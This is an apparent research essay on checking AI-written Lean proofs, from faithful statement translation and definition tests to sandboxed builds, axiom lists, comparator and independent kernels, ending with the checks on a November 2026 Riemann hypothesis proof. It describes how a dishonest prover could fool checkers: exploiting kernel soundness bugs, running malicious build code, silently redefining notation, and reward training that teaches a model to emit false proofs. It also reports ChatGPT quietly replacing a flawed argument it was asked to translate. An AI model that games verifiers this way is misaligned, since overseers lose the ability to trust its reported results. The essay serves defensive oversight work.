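Their first example is a lemma about solving an equation Nφ = F, where N is a differential operator and F is a given smooth function. The paper bounds the solution and its first m derivatives in terms of F and its first m + 4 derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs the first m + 5. The difference comes from how each proof sums a Fourier series, which breaks a function into waves of different frequencies. Each extra derivative of F makes the terms shrink faster by one power of the frequency, and solving the equation loses one power. The terms end up shrinking like the inverse third power of the frequency in the paper and the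 inverse fourth power in the Lean proof. Both series converge, because in two dimensions the terms only have to shrink faster than the inverse second power.

The second example is a bound on pressure that helps show that two solutions must be identical. The bound in the paper depends only on the size of the difference between the solutions, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies. The proofs also differ. At one step the paper cites a theorem from the literature, while the Lean proof uses a more elementary fact.

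None of this puts the breakdown theorem in doubt. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes it, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The extra derivative looks harmless, since F is smooth and so has derivatives of every order. Avigad and colleagues, writing in the same month, also had little doubt that the solution is correct, although they found the written proof mostly incomprehensible.

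The written proof loses support, so a mathematician who wants to reuse the bound with m + 4 derivatives can't cite Lean for it and has to check the paper's own argument. In a simpler example from the study, ChatGPT received a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT was asked to write this argument in Lean and returned a valid proof with the correct factors. If the only test is whether Lean accepts a proof of the right statement, an AI system that receives a flawed argument will do best by replacing it.

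Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a Lean translation may offer no confidence in the written argument. I would put it a little less strongly, because the Lean proof rules out a false conclusion, which is one common sign of a bad argument. But it does not confirm any particular step in the written argument. An overseer who only needs to know that the theorem is true can ignore the written proof, but somebody needs to referee it if the overseer wants to learn from it or build on its lemmas.

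### How hard is faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about translation in general. They imagine a textbook that picks a polynomial equation involving n and several unknowns, and defines N as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. The book then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every n, then N and r do not exist, and a faithful translator would have to refuse to translate the remark.

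To know when to refuse, the translator has to decide whether there is an n for which the equation fails for all values of the unknowns. This is harder than the halting problem. Someone with a hypothetical test for halting could check any single n, but would still have infinitely many to try. The theorem is that when the equation has at least nine unknowns besides n, no algorithm can decide this for every polynomial, even with such a test. Adding more alternations of "there is" and "for all" to the definition of N can make the problem as hard as desired.

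The theorem assumes the translator must answer every such text with either a faithful translation or a correct verdict that none exists. It also treats a text about an undefined number as untranslatable. An overseer can drop the requirement to answer every text, for the same reason that a gatekeeper can refuse programs without proofs. The translator could require a proof that N exists and give up when it has none. Mathlib's function for this, `Nat.find`, takes such a proof as an input. A translator that worked this way would sometimes fail on good texts, but it would never invent a value for N.

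The practical danger is that Lean offers easier ways to write the definition. Here is a simplified version of the study's example:

```
noncomputable def leastNonSum : ℕ :=
  sInf {n : ℕ | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n}
```

`leastNonSum` looks like the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, because every n equals n + 0. But `sInf`, which normally returns the smallest element of a set, returns 0 when the set is empty. Lean therefore treats `leastNonSum` as 0 without warning, and people can prove theorems about it. Similarly, Lean defines 1/0 as 0. These conventions are convenient for experts, but a reader who doesn't know them can misread a statement that looks like ordinary mathematics.

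Meta has tried using AI systems to check translations. In spring 2026 it announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with checks for faithfulness done mostly by other AI systems. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who then looked at the results. Meta counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalized, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the algebraic geometry code had succeeded only on material already in Mathlib. These forum comments cover a small part of the project, so they do not give an overall error rate, but the problems they describe are serious enough that the AI checks cannot be taken on trust.

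AI did better at finding specific mismatches. When Bastounis and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra which passage of the Navier–Stokes paper worried them, it located each discrepancy in a little over three minutes, with line numbers. A person can look up a reported mismatch to check whether it is real, but has nothing to look up if the AI reports that a translation contains no mismatches.

### Testing the definitions

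Mathematicians worked out a good way to test a formal statement before AI systems wrote much Lean code. In December 2020, Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, challenged the formalization community to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen (Corfield, 2020, *The Liquid Tensor Experiment*). A group of Lean users finished the check in 2022.

Much of the work went into stating the theorem formally. According to Tan, a team of experts needed a month just to state the key intermediate theorem in Lean. Buzzard (2025) recalls that its eight-page proof then took six months to formalize. The intermediate theorem concerned fairly elementary objects, and Scholze's notes connected it to the final theorem in under ten lines. Formalizing those lines took the group more than another year, partly because Lean did not yet have the Ext groups that the final theorem is about.

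Roughly, the first Ext group of two objects records the different ways of combining them into a larger one. The theorem is that certain Ext groups are all zero. If the team had accidentally defined Ext so that it was always zero, the theorem would have been trivial. They joked about this after finishing, then realized they needed to convince people it hadn't happened. The Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* describes the folder of examples they put together, in which they proved facts about each definition in the theorem. They wrote the examples for mathematicians with little experience of Lean.

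In one test, the team checked their definition of Ext on a special case with a known answer. The first Ext group of ℤ/n (the group of remainders after division by n) with itself should be ℤ/n. For n = 2, this means there are two ways to build a group of four elements from two copies of ℤ/2. The team proved that their definition gives ℤ/n, so their Ext is not always zero.

A definition can be right in one case and wrong in others, so the team also proved a known consequence that is much more demanding. Only the true Ext groups have a certain "universal property", up to a relabelling of their elements. The team proved that their own version has it, so a reader who knew the theory didn't need to follow the construction. They did the same for the real numbers. Any two ordered number systems in which every bounded, nonempty set has a least upper bound are copies of each other, and the team proved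 that Lean's real numbers are such a system.

The main definition of the theorem's spaces of measures builds them out of finite pieces. To check it, the team wrote an independent second definition, closer to the one in analysis textbooks, and proved that the two give the same object for every input. They also gave a concrete example of a p-Banach space, which the theorem also uses, because a theorem about all p-Banach spaces would be empty if no object satisfied the definition.

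The same tests are useful when an AI system writes the definitions. Each test is a theorem, so the AI system can prove it and the kernel can check the proof. The overseer reads only what the test states, and "the first Ext group of ℤ/n with itself is ℤ/n" is much easier to read than a definition of Ext. But the overseer should choose the tests, because an AI system that chose its own could pick ones that a bad definition passes.

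These methods need care when applied to a whole theorem. If Lean has accepted proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem for every n and for `n = 3`, it will also accept a proof that the two statements are equivalent, because any two true statements imply each other. Deriving a known consequence has the same weakness, since a prover can prove the consequence directly without using the theorem. The Liquid Tensor Experiment avoided this by testing definitions, where a comparison has to hold for every input. For a whole theorem, the useful evidence is a derivation short enough for someone to read and see that it uses the theorem.

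Trying to prove a statement's negation is most useful before anyone has proved the statement. This check would have caught the faulty Fermat statement at once, and an AI system can easily try zeros, empty sets and other extreme cases. Once a sound kernel has accepted the theorem, nobody can prove its negation, but people can still try to derive a contradiction from its assumptions. If they succeed, the theorem is true only because no case satisfies all its assumptions.

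A restatement also has to be written independently, by a person or system unlikely to make the same mistakes. Two people who both forget that ℕ contains 0 will write equivalent statements with the same mistake, and two copies of one AI model seem even more likely to do so. Buzzard has always resisted the idea of trusting AI to formalize definitions, and letting one system both write and approve a definition would be the clearest example of what he objects to.

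Rute recommends settling the statement before the prover starts. Someone the overseer trusts writes a "challenge file" containing the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the prover must prove exactly that theorem. The prover then cannot adjust the statement to suit its proof. Rute also warns that the challenge file may misstate the problem, so it needs the same tests as any other statement. People can at least run those tests before a proof exists, without hurry or excitement.

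## Checking a proof when the prover may cheat

After settling the statement, an overseer can check the proof. Buzzard's other three questions, from the same Xena post, are whether the code compiles, whether the proof uses only the axioms it should, and whether a second kernel also accepts it.

Lean's manual separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead people or exploit a bug. It counts every AI-written proof that nobody has reviewed as malicious. This is a sensible precaution even if most AI systems are honest, because an overseer who can't follow a proof can't tell whether it is honest and so needs checks that would also work on a dishonest one. Lean's developers used to recommend their strictest check only for high-risk cases such as prize competitions, but they now recommend it whenever a proof might be malicious.

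### From the prover's code to a checked theorem

The overseer first builds the project in a sandbox, a part of the computer sealed off from the rest. Building a Lean project runs search procedures and other code that the prover supplied, and this code could delete files or tamper with Lean itself. If it tampered with Lean, later checks on the same machine could not be trusted. Buzzard put Anthropic's Fermat proof in a sandbox for this reason. Code that builds without errors is said to compile.

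Next, the overseer uses `#print axioms` to list the axioms the proof depends on. The list can show `sorryAx` and any axioms the prover has invented. It can also show native evaluation, in which Lean runs a long calculation as compiled code and accepts the result as an axiom. This is faster than calculating in the kernel, but it adds Lean's compiler to the trusted base. Independent checkers can't repeat the calculation because they have no access to the compiler.

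A false proof from September 2026 shows why the list of axioms matters. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short "proof" that Lean marked as correct. The kernel was not at fault. Anyone who listed the proof's axioms would have seen a fourth, for native evaluation, beside the standard three. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and completed the repair five days after it.

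The list of axioms a proof depends on can change even if nobody edits the proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how a website checked its own 26 Lean files using Buzzard's four questions. One short theorem depended on two axioms under Lean 4.35.0 and three under Lean 4.36.0, because the newer version proves a supporting fact differently. The third axiom was standard, so the change was harmless. An overseer should decide in advance which axioms to permit, and if a proof uses only those, shouldn't worry that its list differs from the one the prover published. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the website claimed more than the files prove, a problem that more kernels would not have caught.

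Besides the axioms, the overseer has to check the theorem itself. The prover's files can change how Lean reads a statement, so the overseer can't rely on what Lean displays. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line file for which Lean reports a proof of 1 + 0 = 0. The file changes the meaning of the plus sign, so the theorem is true but is not about addition. All of Lean's standard tools at the time accepted the file.

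A tool called comparator deals with this by using the overseer's challenge file, which must come from a trusted environment. For Fermat's Last Theorem, it could look like this:

```
import Mathlib

theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hn : 3 ≤ n) :
    a^n + b^n ≠ c^n := by
  sorry
```

According to Lean's instructions, comparator takes the challenge file, the prover's solution, the name of the theorem and a list of permitted axioms. The solution passes only if it proves the theorem in the challenge file from those axioms. If the prover has given the plus sign another meaning, the theorem statements in the two files refer to different definitions, so they do not match.

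Comparator makes this comparison on an exported copy of the proof. After the build, it writes the definitions, statements and proof expressions to a data file. A program outside the sandbox validates the file's format and passes the contents to the kernel. The file contains no executable code, so the prover's code can no longer interfere. An older tool, lean4checker, reads Lean's compiled files without validating their format, which makes it less safe against a determined attacker.

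Some Lean users have suggested restricting the code that a Lean project can run. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, rejects this idea in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). He argues that an attacker can get around such restrictions, so the kernel has to reject bad input by itself and run separately from the prover's code.

The last step is to run several independent checkers on the export. A checker can be written in any language, as long as it can read the export format. Lean 4.35.0 has a command for this, `lake check --paranoid`, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in October in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). The command runs the official kernel and four others, plus a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects memory corruption. If any of them rejects the proof, the overseer should treat the theorem as unproved until somebody finds out why.

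### What the checks cost for Fermat's Last Theorem

These steps are easy for a small project but much harder for one like Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that dozens of agents running Claude, the company's AI model, wrote the proof. They worked on Prove2Me, a platform that maps theorems and their dependencies. Earlier attempts without it failed because the agents lost track of the project. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally suggested priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The finished proof uses 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas.

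Prove2Me checks each theorem separately and assumes the statements its proof relies on. This lets many agents work at once, but somebody still has to check that the separate proofs form a complete proof. For example, if two theorems each rely on the other, neither has been proved. When the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, one of the Claude agents told the team that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

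The next morning, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform. A day later they built the whole proof as a single Lean project, set up to fail if the final theorem used any axiom besides the standard three. Comparator then confirmed that the theorem matched a reference file that imports only Mathlib, so readers don't have to trust Claude's definitions to know what the theorem states. Comparator also replayed the entire proof through Lean's kernel. Nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, accepted everything too. Anthropic had modified nanoda to make it faster. The company published the changes and says they don't change the checking rules, which is worth confirming before relying on the result.

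The comparison covers only the final theorem. Along the way, Claude proved several other famous theorems, including Mazur's and Ribet's, but only in the special cases it needed. The project's documentation warns against citing these as the general theorems. Anyone who wants to use one of them should write a separate challenge file for it.

Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the proof, but his own machine quickly ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, so Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. The proof compiled and passed comparator. In Xena, Buzzard reports that it took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. Anthropic reports that a clean build takes 5 hours 52 minutes on 96 cores.

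An overseer without such a machine has to rely on someone else's report that the checks passed. This brings back some of the need to trust people that the proof was supposed to remove, although several organisations can run the same checks and compare results.

The proof takes more work to check partly because of how Claude wrote it. About two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. The proof is also fragile. Moving it from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 meant changing 26% of the files that contain the main theorems. That fragility matters for security because fixes to Lean's kernel arrive in new versions of Lean.

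Building a proof takes far more computing than checking the export. If the Fermat proof takes nearly six hours to build, Mathlib should take about 18 minutes on the same 96 cores. Con-leche, one of the new kernels, checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, roughly a hundredth of the computing needed to build it. In principle, an overseer could skip the build and ask the prover for the export file. The checkers use only what is in that file, so it doesn't matter who made it, provided the overseer compares its theorem and definitions with the challenge file.

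But the current export system doesn't work well for the largest projects. De Moura mentions one repository of over 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of more than a billion. Lean's developers are working on more compact export files and letting independent checkers recheck only the parts of a project that have changed.

### The soundness bugs of 2026

A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. One such proof can be used to prove any statement, because everything follows from a contradiction. For many years people found very few of these bugs in Lean, but that changed in 2026 as AI models became good at finding them. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean's checkers at the Lean FRO (the organisation that develops Lean), describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel, its independent checkers and other proof assistants.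 People found seven soundness bugs in Rocq with Claude's help.

The best-known case in Lean concerns the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody had found an exception when, on 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" made with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

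The "disproof" relied on a bug in the kernel. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reported a much shorter false proof that used the same bug. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour and released a corrected version that day. According to Lean's release notes, the bug worked even against comparator, which at the time used only the official kernel unless the user turned on nanoda.

Kumar's "disproof" had also passed nanoda, because of a separate bug in the version he used. That bug had been fixed about a week earlier, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. The public website for running comparator now uses nanoda by default, and Lean's developers track nanoda's updates every day.

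Other kernel bugs were found that summer, both before and after the Collatz bug. Lean's notes for 22 July describe one that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It did not affect people who used comparator. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI model specialised in security and found six more programming mistakes. Lean's notes for 10 August classify three as definite soundness bugs, one of which could get past comparator when comparator used only the official kernel. Lean's notes for 21 August list further repairs, including fixes for two soundness bugs for which OpenAI's models wrote working false proofs.

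| Release with the fix | Problem | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | The bug behind the Collatz "disproof" | Yes, in an outdated version with its own bug |
| 10 August | Six mistakes found with OpenAI's security model | No, it caught all six |
| 21 August | A kernel bug for which OpenAI's models wrote a false proof | Yes |
| 21 August | A kernel bug for which an OpenAI agent wrote two false proofs | No, it caught both |
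| 21 August | A memory fault in the software that runs the official kernel | No, the fault did not affect it |

These bugs are less alarming for honest proofs than for dishonest ones. De Moura notes that the Collatz bug and the six mistakes from OpenAI's search can be reached only by special code that bypasses Lean's usual front end. An ordinary mistake in a proof would not trigger them, but a prover trying to cheat could have exploited several bugs in 2026. The rate of discovery probably reflects much better searching, since many of these bugs had escaped notice before strong AI models looked for them. It is hard to know how many remain.

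### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss one random mistake in 10,000, and their failures are independent. Only one mistake in 100 million will then get past both, so a second checker is excellent protection against accidents.

Those odds don't apply to a prover that searches for flaws, because it needs only one flaw in each checker and a proof that uses both. If each flaw takes a week to find, fooling two checkers takes about two weeks, plus the time to combine the flaws. Each new checker therefore adds to the work of cheating rather than multiplying it. The checkers are also public, so a prover can test a false proof on its own copies before submitting it. The Collatz "disproof" shows that a single proof can pass two separately written checkers with unrelated bugs.

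Checkers can also share bugs. Lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, had the Collatz bug too, because the relevant code was translated from the official kernel. Nanoda is a separate program in another language, yet it accepted one of the false proofs that the August release blocked. Lean's developers believe lean4lean would have rejected that one. An overseer therefore gains more from a few checkers with different designs than from many that share code.

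Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that independent checkers are worth the trouble. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) compares using them to towing a spare car everywhere and then finding, after a breakdown, that the spare doesn't work either. When he wrote this on 30 July, just after the Collatz case, he knew of no independent checker that had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

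Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all six of the mistakes from OpenAI's search, and in August it caught both false proofs from the OpenAI agent. These results are evidence against Paulson's claim, but the tests used false proofs that people already knew about. The claim may still hold for errors nobody has noticed, which are the ones an overseer most needs a checker to catch.

Paulson also argues that Lean's kernel does too much. It includes complicated rules for defining data types, and he suggests that the Collatz bug came from there. In Isabelle and HOL Light, people derive the same features outside the kernel from a few simple rules, so a mistake in the derivation can't produce a contradiction. This is slow work, but it leaves less code to trust. He recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness.

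The argument for a smaller kernel is strong. It is less clear that people should give up exported proofs, which Paulson considers unnecessary. HOL Light relies on its programming language to stop other code from creating false theorems, and the kernel runs in the same program as that code. With an export, an overseer can check the proof on a machine that has never run anything from the prover, which is a real advantage when the prover may be hostile. Lean's developers accept part of the criticism and are simplifying the logic the kernel has to implement.

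### Checkers that come with proofs

People have responded to the summer's bugs by writing more checkers and proving that some of them work. The Lean Kernel Arena is a public collection of Lean kernels that anyone can add to. Its purpose, according to Lean's June 2026 presentation, is to find bugs by comparing kernels. If two kernels give different results for the same proof, at least one has a bug that neither would have revealed alone. By early December the Arena had 36 checkers. Its tests now include the false proof behind the Collatz case, so a new kernel with the same mistake will fail immediately.

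But testing can't show that a checker has no bugs. Breitner's answer is a verified checker, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a proof of a contradiction. A prover that searches for flaws may then have none left to find in the checker's algorithm. Carneiro has spent several years on such a proof for lean4lean. Breitner wanted something sooner and, during a summer of leave, began experiments that led to con-leche.

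His first attempt was a checker that used set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, to justify every step it took. It could handle a large part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow. Con-leche avoids that bookkeeping because one proof covers every run of the program. Claude wrote the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. Con-leche executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking Mathlib.

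The proof works by translating Lean into set theory. Each Lean statement corresponds to a set, and each proof of the statement corresponds to a member of that set. A contradictory statement such as 0 = 1 corresponds to the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of 0 = 1, that proof would correspond to a member of the empty set, which has no members. So con-leche can't accept such a proof if set theory is consistent.

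Some assumption like the one about set theory is unavoidable. Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so any proof that Lean's logic is consistent has to assume something Lean can't prove.

Con-leche could still give a wrong answer if the compiler turned it into a faulty program. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and then proved in Lean that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Lean and Rust have different compilers, which are unlikely to have the same bug, so if both programs accept a proof, a compiler error is much less likely to be the reason. Paulson mentions an earlier verified checker, Candle, which is a verified version of the proof assistant HOL Light.

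It is odd to ask Claude to write a checker for AI-written proofs, including its own, but an overseer who distrusts Claude doesn't have to take con-leche on trust. If they did, it would add nothing for them. They can check the proof about con-leche with nanoda and the official kernel, which people wrote, and read the theorem it establishes. That theorem is the same for every later proof, so experts need to examine it only once. Many people rushed to use con-leche in November, when the Riemann proof appeared.

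### What an overseer still has to trust

The consistency of set theory is probably the safest of the remaining assumptions, since mathematicians have relied on it for about a century without finding a contradiction. Lean needs slightly more than the standard axioms, ZFC. Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ZFC is consistent with infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals" added, which are infinite sets so large that ZFC can't prove they exist.

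In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Lorenzo Bresolin and Marcello Mamino (2026) prove that Lean can prove exactly the same statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers as this extended set theory. An overseer who accepts the extended set theory therefore has no extra reason to worry about Lean's logic when reading a theorem of this kind, such as Fermat's Last Theorem.

The software and hardware underneath the checkers are a more practical concern. Lean's August release repaired a memory fault that someone could have used to make the official kernel accept a proof of a contradiction. It also replaced an old version of GMP, Lean's library for arithmetic on large numbers, because the old version could produce wrong results in rare cases. A proof about con-leche's algorithm doesn't cover problems like these. Nanoda avoids Lean's memory fault because it runs on different software.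 Repeating the check on a second machine with a different processor can help guard against hardware faults.

Comparator deserves more attention than it gets. If it wrongly reports that the theorem matches the challenge file, all the kernels can correctly accept a proof of the wrong theorem. Running more kernels doesn't help, because kernels don't check whether the theorem is the one the overseer wanted. A second, separately written comparison tool would be a sensible addition and a much smaller program than a kernel. The sandbox also has to be secure, at least when the overseer builds the project on the machine that will later do the checking.

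Finally, somebody has to trust the kernels that checked con-leche's own proof. A verified checker for those kernels would need its own proof, which some program would have to check, and so on without end. But what people have to trust at each stage has become smaller and easier to examine. The kernels are also public, and thousands of people have reason to test them. A bug in one can still affect many proofs at once, so it matters that the kernels differ from one another and are up to date.

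### Would an AI system do this unasked?

Breitner considers the danger of AI agents exploiting such bugs theoretical. He has not seen an agent try this in Lean without being explicitly asked to, though he has seen publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. His experience is useful evidence because he works on Lean's checkers and would probably hear about a real case early. Most of the false proofs of 2026 came from people who wanted to find and fix bugs.

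The Collatz "disproof" is weaker evidence about cheating that succeeds. It attracted attention because the result was so surprising. A false proof of something mathematicians already believe would look like good news, and people might have little reason to investigate it.

Training could also lead a model to use a loophole without any plan to deceive. If developers reward a model whenever Lean accepts its output, a false proof that gets through earns the same reward as a real one, and the model can learn to produce more false proofs. In 2025, Rute mentioned a subtle case of Lean being tricked, involving the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. An OpenAI agent has since shown that AI systems can exploit such loopholes, by turning one kernel bug into two different false proofs.

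The behaviour of current systems is a poor guide to that of much more capable ones, for which an overseer most needs machine-checked proofs. Running all the kernels on a project of ordinary size takes one command, so an overseer gains little by first deciding whether the prover is honest. The overseer can also keep the export file and recheck it whenever a soundness bug in a kernel is fixed. If the proof relied on the bug, the repaired kernel will reject it.

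## The Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026, check by check

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He published the Lean code but no paper for referees to review. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that a prose draft had passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge decided not to publish it. Alpöge also wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

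*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that the code has 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines. Two of those files contain the whole claim. One gives four statements, and the other proves them, along with Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, by citing theorems from the other files.

There were ordinary reasons for suspicion. People announce proofs of the Riemann hypothesis every year, and almost all are wrong. This announcement came a day after Anthropic's shares began trading, which drew comment. Either fact might have affected how much time a referee spent on a prose proof. The kernels' results don't depend on motives or track records, so the volunteers who checked the code could ignore both.

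### The line that people had to judge

The hypothesis is about the zeta function, written ζ. When s is greater than 1, ζ(s) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, so ζ(2) is about 1.645. The sum also works for complex numbers whose real part is greater than 1, and there is exactly one way to extend it smoothly to every other complex number except 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from its zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the extended function is zero only at points whose real part is ½. The positions of these zeros determine how accurately a simple formula can predict the number of primes below any number.

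Mathlib's definition of the conjecture is short. Here it has one clause to a line, with a comment added after each:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ)                           -- for every complex number s
    (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)           -- where zeta is zero,
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))  -- leaving out −2, −4, −6 and so on
    (_ : s ≠ 1),                      -- and leaving out 1,
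    s.re = 1 / 2                      -- the real part of s is one half
```

The last three clauses need some explanation:

- `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` means that no natural number n makes s equal to −2(n + 1). Since n can be 0, this excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on. They are genuine zeros with the wrong real part, and without this clause s = −2 would be a counterexample.
- `s ≠ 1` excludes the one point where ζ has no value.
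- `s.re = 1 / 2` is the conclusion, that the real part of s is ½. Division of natural numbers in Lean rounds down, which would make 1/2 equal to 0, but `s.re` is a real number, so Lean treats the right-hand side as a real number too.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts the history of the clause about 1. A Lean function must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction gives ζ(1) a value of about −0.977. When David Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the hypothesis, it didn't have this clause, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem at 1. If the value there had been 0, s = 1 would have been a counterexample, and the formal statement would have been false only because of an arbitrary value. The clause makes no difference, since Mathlib contains a proof that its value at 1 is not 0, and Lean accepts a proof that the versions with and without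 the clause are equivalent. Still, it is reassuring that experts had argued over this point before there was any proof to check.

Everything else depends on whether `riemannZeta` really is the zeta function. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how Loeffler and Michael Stoll built it for Mathlib. In the same project, they also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would have been hard with a broken theory of these functions.

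A more decisive test, similar to the one the Liquid Tensor Experiment used for Ext, is to check properties that determine the function. Mathlib contains proofs that `riemannZeta s` equals the infinite sum whenever the real part of s is greater than 1, and that the function is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, any two functions with both properties agree at every point other than 1. A reader who knows that theorem can accept the definition without following Loeffler and Stoll's construction. They still have to trust Mathlib's definitions of complex numbers, infinite sums and derivatives, but mathematicians have used those for years in unrelated work.

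The release also proves three statements about Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of ζ that govern primes in arithmetic progressions. Mathlib had no version of these statements, so the release supplies its own, and these need to be read more carefully. One of the functions equals ζ(s) × (1 − 2⁻ˢ). The second factor is 0 when s is 2πi/ln 2 (about 9.06i), which has real part 0. The release excludes such zeros by covering only those with real part strictly between 0 and 1. If it had included real part 0, the statement would have been false. If it had covered only real parts between 0.9 and 1, the theorem would have been much weaker, and only a person reading it would have noticed.

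For all five theorems, Artificial Wasteland counts nineteen lines of statement, or twenty-four with the list of axioms.

### The first day of checks

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled the code on the day of the release and posted each result online as it arrived. The table is based on his page, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), as it stood at 22:05 UTC that day.

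| Check | Result | Finished (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors | 16:43 |
| List the axioms behind the five theorems | Only the three standard ones | Time not given |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | All 8,322 identical, byte for byte | Time not given |
| Replay every compiled file through Lean's kernel | All accepted | About 18:17 |
| Check the exported proof with nanoda | Accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads | 19:05 |
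| Check the exported proof with con-leche | Accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads | 21:19 |
| Compare the five statements with the challenge file, using con-leche | All five match | 21:19 |
| Check every compiled file with lean4lean | All accepted | About 21:55 |
| Check the exported proof with Lean's official kernel | Still running | – |
| Run comparator from start to finish | Statements and axioms passed, kernels still running | – |

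Comparing the Mathlib files shows that nobody had altered the definition of `riemannZeta` used in `RiemannHypothesis`. Comparing the proof with the challenge file also guards against such tampering.

A few apparent failures in the log came from limits in the checkers, not errors in the proof. Five files exceeded lean4lean's default limit on the number of steps, and they passed once Sutherland raised it. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 stopped without giving a verdict because they did not support one kind of data type in the proof. A newer version of con-leche supported it and produced the result in the table. An overseer who automates these checks should record "declined" separately from "rejected", because a refusal, unlike a rejection, is no reason to distrust the theorem, only a reason to find another checker.

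The exported proof is about 62 GB unpacked, and anyone can download it and check it without building the project. According to Sutherland's instructions, con-leche needs about 50 GB of memory and finishes in under four minutes on 64 threads. In September, Buzzard had to borrow a machine with ten times that much memory to build the Fermat proof, which has fewer lines. So an export and a fast checker can make people much less dependent on those with very large computers.

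Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. So did Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who started again from Alpöge's archive. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that compilation, the list of axioms, the kernel replay and nanoda all finished without errors on 21 November. Using Claude to check Claude's proof is somewhat uncomfortable. If these two reports were the only evidence, an overseer who distrusted Claude would have to wonder whether the commands had run as described. But both men published logs, and anyone can type the commands by hand.

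To close a gap in the first day's checks, volunteers also rebuilt the whole project in a sandbox with no network access. According to Maier, the export was identical to the original build's, so tampering during that build can't explain the result. Maier also notes that some of the code bypasses Lean's usual front-end checks, leaving the kernel as the only safeguard. Several of the kernel bugs found in the summer could be reached only by bypassing the front end, which was a specific reason to check this proof with more than one kernel.

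### Certification and the unfinished runs

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared on 21 November, about a day after the release. It is a joint statement, with the endorsement of the Lean FRO and of the Mathlib Initiative, and it expresses "full confidence" that the proof is correct. The reasons follow Buzzard's four questions:

1. The formal statement is Mathlib's own, and experts in Lean and in number theory had already vetted it.
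2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors and had obtained the same export.
3. Two separate tools, comparator and con-leche, had confirmed that the theorem proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
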